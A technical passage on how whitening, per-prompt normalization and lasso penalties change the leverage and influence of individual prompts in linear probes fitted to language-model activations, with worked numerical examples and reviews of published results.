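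| 500 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The prompts have equal leverage and residuals of equal size, so they have the same Cook's distance. If the labels are unbalanced, leverage and influence in the logistic probe can differ between classes, but not between prompts with the same label.

### Why equal leverage doesn't make the probe reliable

The figures in the table would be the same if the labels had been assigned at random, provided each label went to 250 prompts. At λ = 1 the probe would still assign a 99% probability to each prompt's own label. Every prompt has the same leverage because the probe has enough freedom to fit each one separately, and a leverage of 0.82 is very high.

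Statisticians call this pattern data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) cites Ahn and Marron's result that when d is at least n − 1, some directions project each class onto a single point. The whitened probe's direction is the one that puts the two points farthest apart, for a weight vector of given length in the original features. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) reports that researchers have not considered this direction a suitable classifier, because it depends too heavily on the training data and generalizes poorly. Changing λ doesn't help, because it doesn't change the direction.

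A new prompt lies at different distances from different training prompts, so its score can still carry some information. The score is the intercept plus a sum over the training prompts, where each contributes its residual times its whitened inner product with the new prompt, divided by λ. With balanced labels the residuals all have the same size, so the inner products determine how much each training prompt contributes. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion for a broad class of models trained by gradient descent in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. When d is at least n and the whitening map is computed from the training data, the inputs can help such a model generalize only through this kind of interpolation.

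If a team whitens its training and test prompts together before splitting them, and the activation dimension d is at least the total number of prompts, every test prompt gets the same score. This happens because the inner product between a test prompt and a training prompt is the same for every pair, and the residuals sum to zero, so the training prompts' contributions to the score cancel. Wadia and colleagues prove a general version of this, and their models performed at chance in this setting.

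A single prompt can also dominate the probe's direction in the original features even when all the leverages are equal. Suppose two of the 500 prompts have activations only 0.01 apart, and a labelling mistake puts them in different classes. At λ = 1, the probe scores one at 4.67 and the other at −4.67. The weight vector in the original features needs a component of 933 along the line between them to turn a difference of 0.01 into a gap of 9.33. If much smaller weights would separate the other prompts, that one mistake determines most of the probe's direction. Searching for near-duplicate prompts with conflicting labels before whitening is worthwhile because they can't be identified from the leverages.

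Holstege and colleagues consider equal margins an advantage because a probe that relies on a shortcut often gets larger margins on the prompts where the shortcut works, and whitening discourages those excess margins. Their argument concerns which features the probe uses, and it can hold even when the leverages are undesirably high.

### Partial whitening

In practice, teams often whiten only partly, by limiting how much they stretch low-variance directions or by dropping those directions. One formula covers the common versions. Let v_j = s_j²/n be the variance along principal direction j, and suppose the preprocessing divides that direction by √δ_j. The least-squares ridge leverage is then

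h_i(λ) = 1/n + Σ_j u_ij² · s_j²/(s_j² + λδ_j).

δ_j is 1 for raw features and v_j for exactly whitened features. A larger δ_j means the penalty removes more leverage along that direction.

#### Adding a constant to the variances

A common compromise whitens with Σ + εI instead of Σ, so that δ_j = v_j + ε. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) uses this form of ZCA whitening for images, and describes ε as adding numerical stability and acting as a low-pass filter. The leverage becomes

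h_i(λ) = 1/n + Σ_j u_ij² · s_j²/(s_j²(1 + λ/n) + λε).

At ε = 0, the formula gives the exact whitening result, which divides every direction by 1 + λ/n. When ε is much larger than every v_j, it approaches s_j²/(s_j² + λε), the ridge leverage on raw features with penalty λε. The next table shows both extremes for prompts C and D at λ = 100, again without the intercept.

| ε | Prompt C | Prompt D |
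|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact whitening) | 0.042 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

D stops having the highest leverage at ε ≈ 0.16. The variances along the two principal directions are 1.9 and 0.1, so an ε that is small relative to the first can be large relative to the second. Since ε is a variance, its effect depends on the units of the features. Standardizing the features first makes their average variance 1 and gives ε a consistent meaning.

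This compromise is closer to ordinary ridge than it appears. Factoring 1 + λ/n out of the denominator leaves s_j² + μ, where

μ = λε/(1 + λ/n).

In least squares, the ranking is therefore the same as for a ridge probe on unwhitened features with penalty μ. The probe's direction is also the same, and only the spread of its scores differs. A team that already tunes λ on unwhitened features can get all of these directions without whitening.

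ε limits the damage from a heavy penalty. However large λ becomes, μ never exceeds nε, so the fraction of leverage kept by a direction with variance ε is at least half the fraction kept by the highest-variance directions. Unwhitened features have no such limit, and as λ grows, ranking activations by leverage eventually becomes the same as ranking them by Euclidean distance from the mean.

The two fits are not equivalent for a logistic probe, because its loss isn't quadratic. Whitening with Σ + εI combines a penalty on the variance of the scores with an ordinary ridge penalty on the weights.

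With more features than prompts, any ε above zero makes the leverages unequal again. The differences come entirely from the unwhitened variances, as they do for ridge, so prompts whose activations have very large norms tend to rank highest.

#### Nonlinear shrinkage

Sample variances along principal directions are more spread out than the true variances. Suppose 250 independent Gaussian features all have a true variance of 1, and a team estimates their covariance from 500 prompts. Random-matrix theory predicts sample variances from about 0.09 to 2.9 along the principal directions. Exact whitening would stretch the direction with the lowest sample variance by a factor of about 3.4, even though its true variance is 1, the same as every other direction's.

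Nonlinear shrinkage corrects for this. Holstege and colleagues use an estimator by Ledoit and Wolf that keeps the sample principal directions but adjusts the variance along each separately. In the example, a perfect adjustment would set every δ_j to 1 and leave the features unchanged. The leverages would then equal those of ridge on the raw features, and under a heavy penalty they would rank prompts by distance in the true population.

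Exact whitening restores the unpenalized ranking, which is based on the sample covariance and so has this noise whenever d is a sizeable fraction of n. Unlike ε, the adjustments need no tuning and can treat two low-variance directions differently. When d exceeds n − 1, Holstege and colleagues adjust only the nonzero variances, so the method still gives no information about directions in which the training prompts don't vary.

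A team can also estimate the covariance from other prompts. These don't need labels, so it may be easy to collect tens of thousands of them. Whitening 500 labelled prompts with a covariance estimated from 50,000 unlabelled ones doesn't make the 500 equidistant. Under a heavy penalty, their leverage ranks them by how unusual they are relative to the 50,000, which is probably what an auditor wants to know. Under a light penalty, with more features than labelled prompts, every leverage is still close to 1.

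#### Keeping only the top principal components

Truncation keeps the q highest-variance directions and drops the rest, which is the same as making δ_j infinite for every dropped direction. If the team also whitens the q directions it keeps, prompt i has leverage

h_i(λ) = 1/n + (Σ_{j≤q} u_ij²)/(1 + λ/n).

This still ranks activations by leverage when d ≥ n, rather than leaving them all tied, provided q < n − 1. The ranking doesn't depend on λ, and the total leverage is at most q + 1.

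Rathmayr and colleagues don't whiten the 512 components they keep. With so many responses and λ = 1, whitening would have made little difference to the leverages in a least-squares version of their probe, because any component with a variance above 0.01 keeps more than 99% of its leverage without it. Nearly all of the reduction in leverage comes from the truncation. Keeping 256 components instead would halve the total leverage, and it lowered their test AUROC by at most 0.007.

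Truncation brings back some dependence on scale, because the units of the features determine which directions have the highest variance. Standardizing the features first can therefore change which directions are kept, although it makes no difference before exact whitening.

Dropping directions can also hide unusual prompts. If a team keeps only the first direction in the correlated example, D's leverage falls to the intercept's 0.01, the lowest possible value, although D would have the higher leverage if the team kept both directions and whitened them. An auditor can compute each activation's squared distance from the subspace the probe uses, and list the prompts with the largest distances next to those with the highest leverage. To catch prompts like D, whose distance is only 1.2, the auditor should first divide each dropped coordinate by its standard deviation. This works only if there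 are far fewer dropped directions than prompts, because otherwise the prompts again become nearly equidistant.

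## How layer normalization and unit-length scaling change leverage

Standardizing and whitening apply the same linear map to every prompt's activation, so without a penalty they don't change leverage as long as the map is invertible. Per-prompt normalization divides each activation by its own size, which shrinks long activations more than short ones. This changes how prompts rank by leverage even without a penalty.

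### Three ways to normalize an activation

The simplest method divides an activation by its length. RMSNorm and LayerNorm, which are layers inside language models, do something similar, and teams also apply them to activations before fitting a probe. The last column shows the result for the activation (1, 2, 6), with gains of 1 and shifts of 0.

| Method | Subtracts the activation's own mean | Divides by | Learned parameters | (1, 2, 6) becomes |
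|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit length | No | Its length, ‖x‖ | None | (0.16, 0.31, 0.94) |
| RMSNorm | No | Its root mean square, ‖x‖/√d | A gain for each feature | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) |
| LayerNorm | Yes | The standard deviation of its d numbers | A gain and a shift for each feature | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |

The mean and standard deviation in the LayerNorm row are computed over the d numbers in one activation, whereas standardizing computes them for one feature across the prompts. All three methods give the same output for an activation and for twice that activation. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) applies LayerNorm to hidden states before using them to detect hallucinations, and its formula adds a small constant ε to the variance so that the divisor is never zero.

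### Why the invariance fails

The factor c_i that multiplies prompt i's activation x_i is 1/‖x_i‖ for unit-length scaling and √d/‖x_i‖ for RMSNorm. For LayerNorm, it is √d divided by the activation's length after subtracting its own mean.

Whitening turns the feature matrix X into XR, whose columns are combinations of the old columns. Normalization rescales the rows instead, turning X into CX, where C is a diagonal matrix of the factors c_i. Unless the activations are arranged in a special way, such as all having the same length, no single matrix R can reproduce this rescaling, so the column space and the leverages change.

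Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, split LayerNorm into four operations and show that their probe can absorb three of them: subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gains and adding the shifts. The probe can't absorb the fourth, division by the standard deviation, because the divisor differs between tokens.

For a least-squares probe without an intercept, the leverage after normalization is

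h_i = c_i² x_iᵀ(Σ_k c_k² x_k x_kᵀ)⁻¹x_i.

This is the leverage of prompt i in a weighted regression on the raw activations, with weight c_k² on prompt k. Under unit-length scaling the weight is 1/‖x_k‖², so an activation ten times as long as another gets a hundredth of the weight. The weighted regression uses labels y_k/c_k instead of y_k, but least-squares leverage doesn't depend on labels.

An intercept complicates this, because normalization doesn't rescale the column of ones. Prompt i's row is (1, c_i x_i), which equals c_i times (1/c_i, x_i). The leverages are therefore those of a weighted regression with no constant term and with 1/c_i as an extra feature. For unit-length scaling, 1/c_i is the activation's length. Doubling an activation can't change its class, so the probe's boundary in the space of raw activations becomes a cone instead of a flat surface.

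### A long activation and a short one

Suppose a least-squares probe without an intercept is fit to 100 prompts with feature values of 1 or −1 and one prompt with a value of 10. The squared values sum to 200, so the prompt at 10 has a leverage of 100/200 = 0.5. Scaling to unit length changes its value to 1 and reduces its leverage to 1/101, or about 0.01, the same as every other prompt's. If the probe has an intercept and the 100 prompts are split evenly between 1 and −1, scaling reduces the leverage from 0.50 to 0.02.

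Very short activations have the opposite problem, because scaling them to unit length can give them high leverage. Suppose the first of two features is signal and the second is noise. A hundred prompts have activations at (±10, ±0.1), 25 at each combination of signs, and one more has its activation at (0, 0.1). This prompt has no signal, and its noise is no larger than the others'. Its leverage without an intercept is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. Scaling to unit length moves it to (0, 1) and the others to about (±1, ±0.01). Its noise is now 100 times as large as theirs, and its leverage is 0.99.

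The constant ε helps only if the activation is tiny in absolute terms. With ε = 0.00001, the divisor can't fall below about 0.003, which is too small to matter here. Activations that short are unlikely beyond a model's first layers. According to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), only the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, come close to zero length. But the example depends on relative length, so even a long activation could cause trouble if the others were 100 times longer.

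Unit-length scaling increases the long prompt's leverage on a logistic probe, although it decreases the prompt's leverage on a least-squares probe. Suppose the sign of the feature matches the label for 80 of the 100 ordinary prompts, the long prompt at 10 has the label 1, and there is no intercept. A logistic probe fitted to the raw activations gives the long prompt a probability so close to 1 that its leverage is only 0.000006. Unit-length scaling raises the leverage to 0.01.

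Long activations can still distort the raw logistic probe. If the prompt at 10 has the wrong label, the raw probe's slope falls from 1.39 to 0.85, although the prompt's leverage is still only 0.001. On unit-length activations, the same mistake lowers the slope only to 1.34. Normalization therefore limits how far a mislabelled long prompt can move a logistic probe, though the leverages alone would suggest the reverse. The quotient h_i/w_i is a better guide to this effect, since it falls from about 4.8 on the raw activations to 0.06 on the unit-length ones.

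### Equal lengths don't give equal leverage

After scaling, the short prompt in the two-feature example has the same length as the others, but its leverage is nearly a hundred times their average. Without a penalty, a prompt's leverage after scaling depends on how rare its direction is. If the directions cover the space evenly, every prompt has a leverage of d/n in a least-squares fit without an intercept.

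A ridge penalty changes this. Without an intercept, a heavy penalty gives every unit-length activation nearly the same leverage, about 1/λ in least squares. With an intercept, a heavy penalty ranks prompts by distance from the mean, as before, and the mean is now the average of the unit-length activations. If that average has length ρ and prompt i is at an angle θ_i to it, the squared distance is

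1 + ρ² − 2ρ cos θ_i.

The prompts that point furthest from the mean direction therefore have the highest leverage. If ρ = 0.9, the average squared distance from the mean is 0.19, while a prompt at right angles to the mean direction has a squared distance of 1.81, about 9.5 times the average. A prompt in the opposite direction has the maximum, 3.61. If ρ is close to zero, all the distances are about 1 and the ranking carries little information.

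Unit-length scaling also makes a given λ regularize more strongly. RMSNorm with gains of 1 gives activations a length of √d instead of 1, so with 4,096 features, λ = 1 on unit-length activations is equivalent to λ = 4,096 on RMSNorm activations. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) scales activations to unit length without standardizing them and fits its probes with scikit-learn's logistic regression at C = 1. With 500 prompts, these settings keep the average leverage at or below about 0.2 for any number of features, because the squared lengths sum to 500 and no w_i exceeds 0.25.

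### Centring before and after normalizing

Centring each feature over the prompts after normalization doesn't change leverage if the probe's intercept is unpenalized. Centring before normalization gives different activations, because each activation's length is then its distance from the mean activation.

To compare the two orders, take 100 prompts with three features, the first of which is always 10. Of these prompts, 96 are ordinary and differ from the mean (10, 0, 0) by 1, either up or down, in the second or third feature, with 24 prompts in each of these four directions. The other four are unusual and differ from the mean by 5, one in each direction. The table gives least-squares leverages with a free intercept.

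| Preprocessing | Ordinary, λ = 0 | Unusual, λ = 0 | Ordinary, λ = 1 | Unusual, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.265 | 0.020 | 0.263 |
| Normalize, then centre | 0.022 | 0.479 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
| Centre, then normalize | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Normalizing first raises the unusual prompts' unpenalized leverage from 0.265 to 0.479. Their activations are slightly longer, so dividing by length turns the 10 in the first feature into 0.89 for them and 0.995 for the ordinary prompts. This feature was constant before normalization, but now it distinguishes the four unusual prompts from the ordinary ones, and the probe can assign it a weight. When activations share a large mean, their unit-length versions can therefore still contain information about their original lengths.

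At λ = 1, the penalty suppresses this small difference. Excluding the intercept's share, the unusual prompts then have about 22 times the leverage of the ordinary ones, compared with 25 times on raw activations.

Centring the activations before scaling them to unit length makes all 100 prompts equally far from the mean, so an auditor can no longer tell from leverage which ones were unusual. Prompts close to the mean can also have the same problem as short activations, though few are likely to be that close in thousands of dimensions.

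The order also affects deletion tests. Normalization on its own uses no information from other prompts, so deleting one prompt leaves the other activations unchanged. If centring comes first, deleting a prompt shifts the mean, and recomputing the mean slightly changes every remaining activation. A team should decide whether to recompute it.

### LayerNorm's gains and its missing direction

A model learns a gain g_j for each feature j in each normalization layer. The gains rescale the features in the same way for every prompt, so if none of them is zero, they affect leverage only when the probe is fit with a penalty. With a ridge penalty, a feature with a gain of 0.5 incurs 16 times the penalty of a feature with a gain of 2 for the same effect on the score.

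Two teams can get different ridge leverages from the same layer if one records the output of the model's own normalization layer, which includes the gains, and the other normalizes the activations itself, without gains. Standardizing the features afterwards removes the difference, because each feature's standard deviation is proportional to the size of its gain. The shifts don't affect leverage if the intercept is unpenalized.

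LayerNorm also subtracts each activation's own mean, so before the gains are applied, the d numbers in every output sum to zero and one direction has no variance. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, show that after the gains, this direction has entries proportional to 1/g_j for any inputs, provided no gain is zero. RMSNorm has no such direction. In their tests on nine LayerNorm models with random weights, the predicted direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 with the measured lowest-variance direction.

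A probe on LayerNorm outputs therefore has at most d useful parameters, including the intercept, and XᵀX has no inverse even with many prompts. Orthogonal methods or a pseudoinverse still give the leverages. Whitening is riskier because rounding errors can give the missing direction a tiny positive variance. If the whitening routine doesn't drop this direction, it would scale those errors up to unit variance, and prompts could gain leverage from them.

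### How much activation lengths vary

How much normalization changes leverage depends on how much the activations differ in length. Many probes use the residual stream, the running vector that each block of a model reads from and adds to. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) fits probes to residual activations taken from Llama-3.3-70B before the layer norm. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* explains that pre-norm models normalize only the copy that each block reads, so the stream stays unnormalized and grows with depth.

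The longest activations are usually at the first token. This token is often an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of the attention from later tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports first-token lengths of about 593 in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B and 265 in those of Mistral-7B. Both are about 14 times the typical length at later positions in the same layer.

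In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), the length of the first token's activation vector in GPT-2 Medium grows from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer, but stays between about 300 and 500 in a version of the model without LayerNorm. Changing the attention mechanism can also reduce these spikes in size. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate is 17,536 in a standard version of Pythia-410M, where it occurs at the first token, and 378 in a version with gated attention.

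Both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B start each prompt with the same marker token, and later tokens can't affect its activation. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that this activation was identical across eight prompts. A sink can also form without the marker. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that when the marker was removed, the first remaining token became a sink within two blocks.

A probe that reads the last token avoids the first-token spike in any prompt longer than one token, but the last token can also have a spike. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that periods and newlines can produce very large activations by a mechanism similar to the first token's. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traces each token of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in models that mix two kinds of attention, and finds the large activations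 at "Summer" and the first period. If only some prompts in a fitting set end in a newline, a few could have far longer activations for that reason alone.

Prompts with one very large coordinate can still have high leverage after unit-length scaling. In the earlier example, one coordinate is 1,000 for five prompts and 0 for the other 495. Suppose the remaining coordinates have a combined length of 40 for every prompt. After scaling, the large coordinate is 0.999 for the five prompts, and the rest of their activation has shrunk to a length of 0.04. The coordinate still gives each of them a leverage of about 0.2 without a penalty and 0.16 at λ = 1, because their activations point in a very different direction from those of the other prompts.

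In Llama-3.2-3B, averaging activations over tokens also makes the shortest prompts outliers along the marker token's direction. The marker's fixed activation adds a vector of length 593/T to the average over T tokens, which is 59 for a ten-token prompt and 6 for a 100-token prompt. A typical later token's activation has a length of about 42. Normalizing the average afterwards doesn't help, because it already points partly towards the marker.

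It is better to leave out the first token or normalize each token before averaging. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses both as checks on its measurements. In Gemma-3-12B, where the first token's length reaches 11 times the reference level at layer 7, normalizing each token alone reversed the sign of the gap the paper measures.

### Do probes lose accuracy without length?

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compares linear probes on raw activations, unit-length activations and activation length alone. The comparison covers seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity.

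They also measured how much activation lengths vary three-quarters of the way through each model. The variation columns below give the standard deviation of the lengths as a percentage of their mean, averaged over ten text collections. The accuracy column covers the four datasets. The last column gives the largest difference, in percentage points, between the raw and unit-length probes on any of those datasets.

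| Model | Variation at the last prompt token | Variation over all prompt tokens | Accuracy on raw activations | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 74–89% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 66–88% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 70–92% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 126% | 80–93% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 82–93% | 0.5 |
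| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 100% | 58–75% | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 84–92% | 0.6 |

Unit-length scaling always changed accuracy by less than one point, and raised it about as often as it lowered it. Probes on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that these concepts are encoded mainly in the activations' directions.

This is a weak test for the Llama and Qwen models if the probes read the last prompt token. When lengths vary by only 6% to 9%, dividing by length is almost the same as dividing every activation by one constant, which would not change an unpenalized probe's predictions or the activations' leverage. At 8% variation, an activation two standard deviations longer than average has only about 1.34 times the average squared length. Normalization can therefore have little effect on accuracy or leverage.

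In Gemma, an activation two standard deviations longer than average would have about 3.3 times the average squared length, so normalization could considerably change how the prompts rank by leverage. This makes Gemma's small accuracy differences more informative, although its probes were also the least accurate. The variation in activation length also depends on the text. In Gemma it ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers, so teams would need to measure it on their own prompts.

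Vigneaux and colleagues found a similarly small effect with a different kind of probe, which reconstructs a sentence's grammatical tree from GPT-2's activations. At its best, the probe recovered 77.55% of the tree's edges from raw activations and 77.41% from layer-normalized ones. The two scores differed by more than 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest positions in the model, where the lengths of the raw activations grow sharply.

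Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, report a clearer benefit from normalization. Their detector projects the last token's activation at every layer onto a direction for harmful content, and classifies the prompt by how the projection changes with depth. They say unit-length scaling raises F1, which combines precision and recall, by 1.3 to 1.8 points, though their table shows gains of 1.8 to 2.3 points over no normalization. Since activations grow with depth, much of this gain may come from making layers comparable, which wouldn't help a probe on a single layer.

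### When length carries the label

If two prompts with opposite labels have activations (1, 1) and (3, 3), unit-length scaling makes the activations identical, so no probe on the scaled activations can separate the prompts. RMSNorm also makes them identical. LayerNorm would fail on both, because the features within each activation are equal and so have zero variance.

In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) compared two image models, MambaOut and VMamba, which represent an image as a grid of activations. In MambaOut the longest activations fall on the object in the image, while in VMamba they often fall on the background. Yu and Park scaled each activation to unit length and gave it on its own to the model's existing classifier. Average accuracy was 31.5% for MambaOut and 52.5% for VMamba.

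Unit-length scaling also lowered scores in segmentation, which labels every part of an image. MambaOut's score fell from 47.1 to 41.5, but VMamba's fell only from 47.9 to 47.5. The first test used a classifier trained on activations with their original lengths, so refitting it might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Even so, scaling affected two models with nearly equal original scores differently, so a team can't assume length is irrelevant.

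A team can quickly check whether length predicts the label by training a probe on length alone. If the probe does well above chance on held-out prompts, whether to keep length depends on why it is predictive. In the opening deception example, deceptive prompts might have longer activations only because more of them end in a newline, and discarding length would then remove a shortcut. If length reflects the property itself, the team can add the logarithm of the length as an extra feature after normalizing. Prompts with extreme lengths get some leverage back through this feature, but much less than their raw activations might have given them. In the one-feature example, the prompt at 10 would be 2.3 units from the others on the logarithmic feature instead of 9 or 11 on the raw one. Without a penalty, a prompt would still have a leverage of 1 if it were the only one whose length differed from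 the rest, so the extra feature needs a ridge penalty or enough prompts of varied length.

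## How a lasso penalty changes leverage in jumps

A ridge penalty reduces leverage gradually in every direction. A lasso penalty sets some of the probe's weights to exactly zero, and features with zero weight contribute nothing to any prompt's leverage. The remaining features form the active set. With a least-squares loss, each prompt has the same leverage as in an unpenalized fit on those features alone. As the penalty strength λ or the scale of a feature changes, leverage therefore stays constant until a feature enters or leaves the active set, and then it jumps.

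### Leverage on the active features

Suppose a least-squares lasso probe minimizes half the sum of squared residuals plus λ Σ |β_j|, with centred activations and a free intercept. Write J for the active set, X_J for the columns of X in it and s_J for the signs of their weights. At the minimum, each active feature satisfies X_jᵀ(y − ŷ) = λ sign(β_j), while each inactive feature has a product with the residuals, X_jᵀ(y − ŷ), between −λ and λ. Solving the first condition gives

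β_J = (X_JᵀX_J)⁻¹(X_Jᵀy − λs_J).

As long as J and the signs stay the same, the penalty only subtracts a constant from the weights. Differentiating the fitted values with respect to y_i removes that constant, so λ disappears from the leverage:

h_i = 1/n + x_iJᵀ(X_JᵀX_J)⁻¹x_iJ,

where x_iJ holds prompt i's values on the active features. This is the leverage prompt i would have in an unpenalized probe fitted to those features alone.

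The formula gives the true rate of response only if a small change in a label leaves J unchanged. *Degrees of Freedom in Lasso Problems* (Tibshirani and Taylor, 2012) proves that this holds for almost every vector of labels. When there are more features than prompts, several active sets can fit the data equally well. The paper also shows that the columns in each of these sets almost always span the same space, so the leverages don't depend on which set the solver finds.

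Rescaling the active features doesn't change the leverage h_i if the active set J stays the same, by the same proof as for an unpenalized probe. But rescaling can change J. Multiplying feature j by r_j is equivalent to changing the penalty on its original weight from λ to λ/r_j, so larger features enter J more easily. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise alike, λ = 1 on the larger layer acts like λ = 0.1 on the smaller one for a lasso probe, and like λ = 0.01 for a ridge probe.

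The labels also affect leverage, even in least squares, because they help determine J. So relabelling the same prompts for a different property can change which of them have high leverage.

For a logistic probe, the same differentiation gives

h_i = w_i · x_iJᵀ(X_JᵀWX_J)⁻¹x_iJ,

with a column of ones in X_J for the intercept. Rescaling an active feature can change this leverage even if J stays the same. The effective penalty on that feature changes, which moves the fitted probabilities and therefore the weights w_i.

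A lasso penalty does not limit the influence of outliers on the features it keeps. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) studies how the fit changes when a vanishingly small amount of contamination is added at one point. For a lasso with one feature, the effect is zero if the penalty has removed the feature. Otherwise, the effect can grow without limit as the contaminating point's feature value or label becomes more extreme.

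### Lasso degrees of freedom

The leverages of a least-squares lasso probe sum to 1 plus the rank of X_J, and that rank usually equals the number of active features. If a probe uses 20 of 4,000 features and is fit to 500 prompts, its average leverage is 21/500, or 0.042. With a light enough penalty, the active set can grow to n − 1 features, and every prompt then has a leverage of 1.

Tibshirani and Taylor prove that, on average, this sum doesn't understate the probe's flexibility, even though the lasso searched through 4,000 features to find those 20. They define degrees of freedom by how strongly the fitted values covary with the labels, which includes any effect of the search. For labels with independent, normally distributed noise, the degrees of freedom equal 1 plus the expected rank of X_J. They explain that the lasso also shrinks the weights of the features it selects, which offsets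 the flexibility gained from searching. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a probe's binary labels, although the leverages have the same sum for any labels.

The offset disappears if a team uses the lasso only to choose features and then refits an unpenalized probe to them. The refitted probe has the same least-squares leverages as the lasso probe, but these leverages no longer account for the search for features.

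### The two prompts again

In the earlier two-prompt example, XᵀX = diag(10000, 100), prompt A is at (30, 0) and prompt B is at (0, 4). For the lasso we also need the labels. Suppose 50 of the 100 prompts have label 1 and 50 have label −1, and the features' products with the labels, X_jᵀy, are 400 and 60. The features' correlations with the label are then 0.4 and 0.6.

The features are uncorrelated, so each one is active exactly when the absolute value of its product with the labels exceeds λ. Standardizing divides the first feature by 10, which changes the products to 40 and 60. The table again omits the intercept's contribution of 0.01.

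| Features | λ | Active features | Leverage of A | Leverage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Below 60 | Both | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Raw | 60 to 400 | First only | 0.09 | 0 |
| Standardized | Below 40 | Both | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Standardized | 40 to 60 | Second only | 0 | 0.16 |

Only A has any leverage beyond the intercept's share on raw features at λ = 100, and only B does on standardized features at λ = 50. A ridge penalty of 100 on the raw features left the two prompts with nearly equal leverage. The second feature has small values, so the raw lasso drops it first even though it has the stronger correlation with the label.

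Leverage doesn't measure how much the probe uses a feature. At λ = 59 on raw features, the second feature's weight is (60 − 59)/100 = 0.01, compared with 0.6 without a penalty, yet B still has its full leverage of 0.16. A small increase in λ removes both the weight and the leverage, but the probe's predictions barely change because the weight was already close to zero.

Refitting without a penalty would make the predictions jump too. The second feature's refitted weight is 0.6 whenever the lasso selects it, so as λ crosses 60, B's score changes by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is more than the difference between the two labels.

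### Features that distinguish only one prompt

When a standardized feature differed on only one of 500 prompts, a ridge penalty of λ = 100 left that prompt with a leverage of 0.83 from the feature. With a lasso penalty, the prompt's leverage is exactly 1 if the feature's coefficient is nonzero, and the feature adds nothing to the leverage if its coefficient is zero.

Whether the lasso uses the feature depends on the unusual prompt's residual. The prompt's z-score is 22.3 and the residuals sum to zero when the intercept is free, so the feature's dot product with the residuals is 22.4 times the prompt's residual. The lasso therefore gives the feature a nonzero weight if the prompt's residual would otherwise be larger than λ/22.4 in absolute value. This also holds for a logistic probe. With λ = 1, the cut-off is 0.045, so the lasso will use the feature to fit that one prompt more closely if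 the rest of the probe gives the prompt's label a probability below about 0.955.

A larger λ prevents this. Residuals in a logistic probe can't exceed 1, so no such feature can become active at λ = 23. On the raw activations, a difference of 0.001 could make the feature active only if λ were below 0.001. Teams that fit lasso probes to standardized sparse-autoencoder features have particular reason to check for this problem, since some of those features may be nonzero for only one prompt in the fitting set.

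### Why rotation matters for the lasso but not for ridge

Rotating the features leaves Σ β_j² unchanged but can change Σ |β_j|. For example, the weight vector (1, 0) has an absolute sum of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has an absolute sum of 1.41. The lasso therefore favours weight vectors that lie along the feature axes, so choosing different axes can give a different probe.

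PCA and ZCA whitening differ only by a rotation, so they give the same ridge leverages. With a lasso penalty, the probe selects principal components after PCA whitening and features that resemble the originals after ZCA whitening.

The earlier correlated example, with 100 prompts and two standardized features whose correlation is 0.9, shows how much this can matter. Prompt C stands out along the sum of the features, which is the first principal direction, and prompt D along their difference. Suppose the labels are again half 1 and half −1, with a correlation of 0.5 with the sum and 0.3 with the difference. The table gives the leverages at λ = 40, excluding the intercept's contribution of 0.01.

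| Features | Feature the lasso selects | C, lasso | D, lasso | C, ridge | D, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized | First original feature | 0.080 | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.029 |
| PCA-whitened | Sum of the features | 0.084 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.103 |
| ZCA-whitened | Near-copy of the first feature | 0.042 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 0.103 |

After PCA whitening, the two features' products with the labels are 50 and 30, so at λ = 40 only the sum is active and D has no leverage from it. After ZCA whitening, the products are 57 and 14. The active feature is now a mixture of the sum and the difference, and D has more leverage than C. An auditor ranking prompts by leverage would therefore get a different top prompt depending on which whitening was used.

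In this example, the ZCA-whitened version of the first feature has a correlation of only 0.85 with the original, lower than the correlation between the two original features. Strong correlations between the original features limit how close ZCA can keep the whitened features to them.

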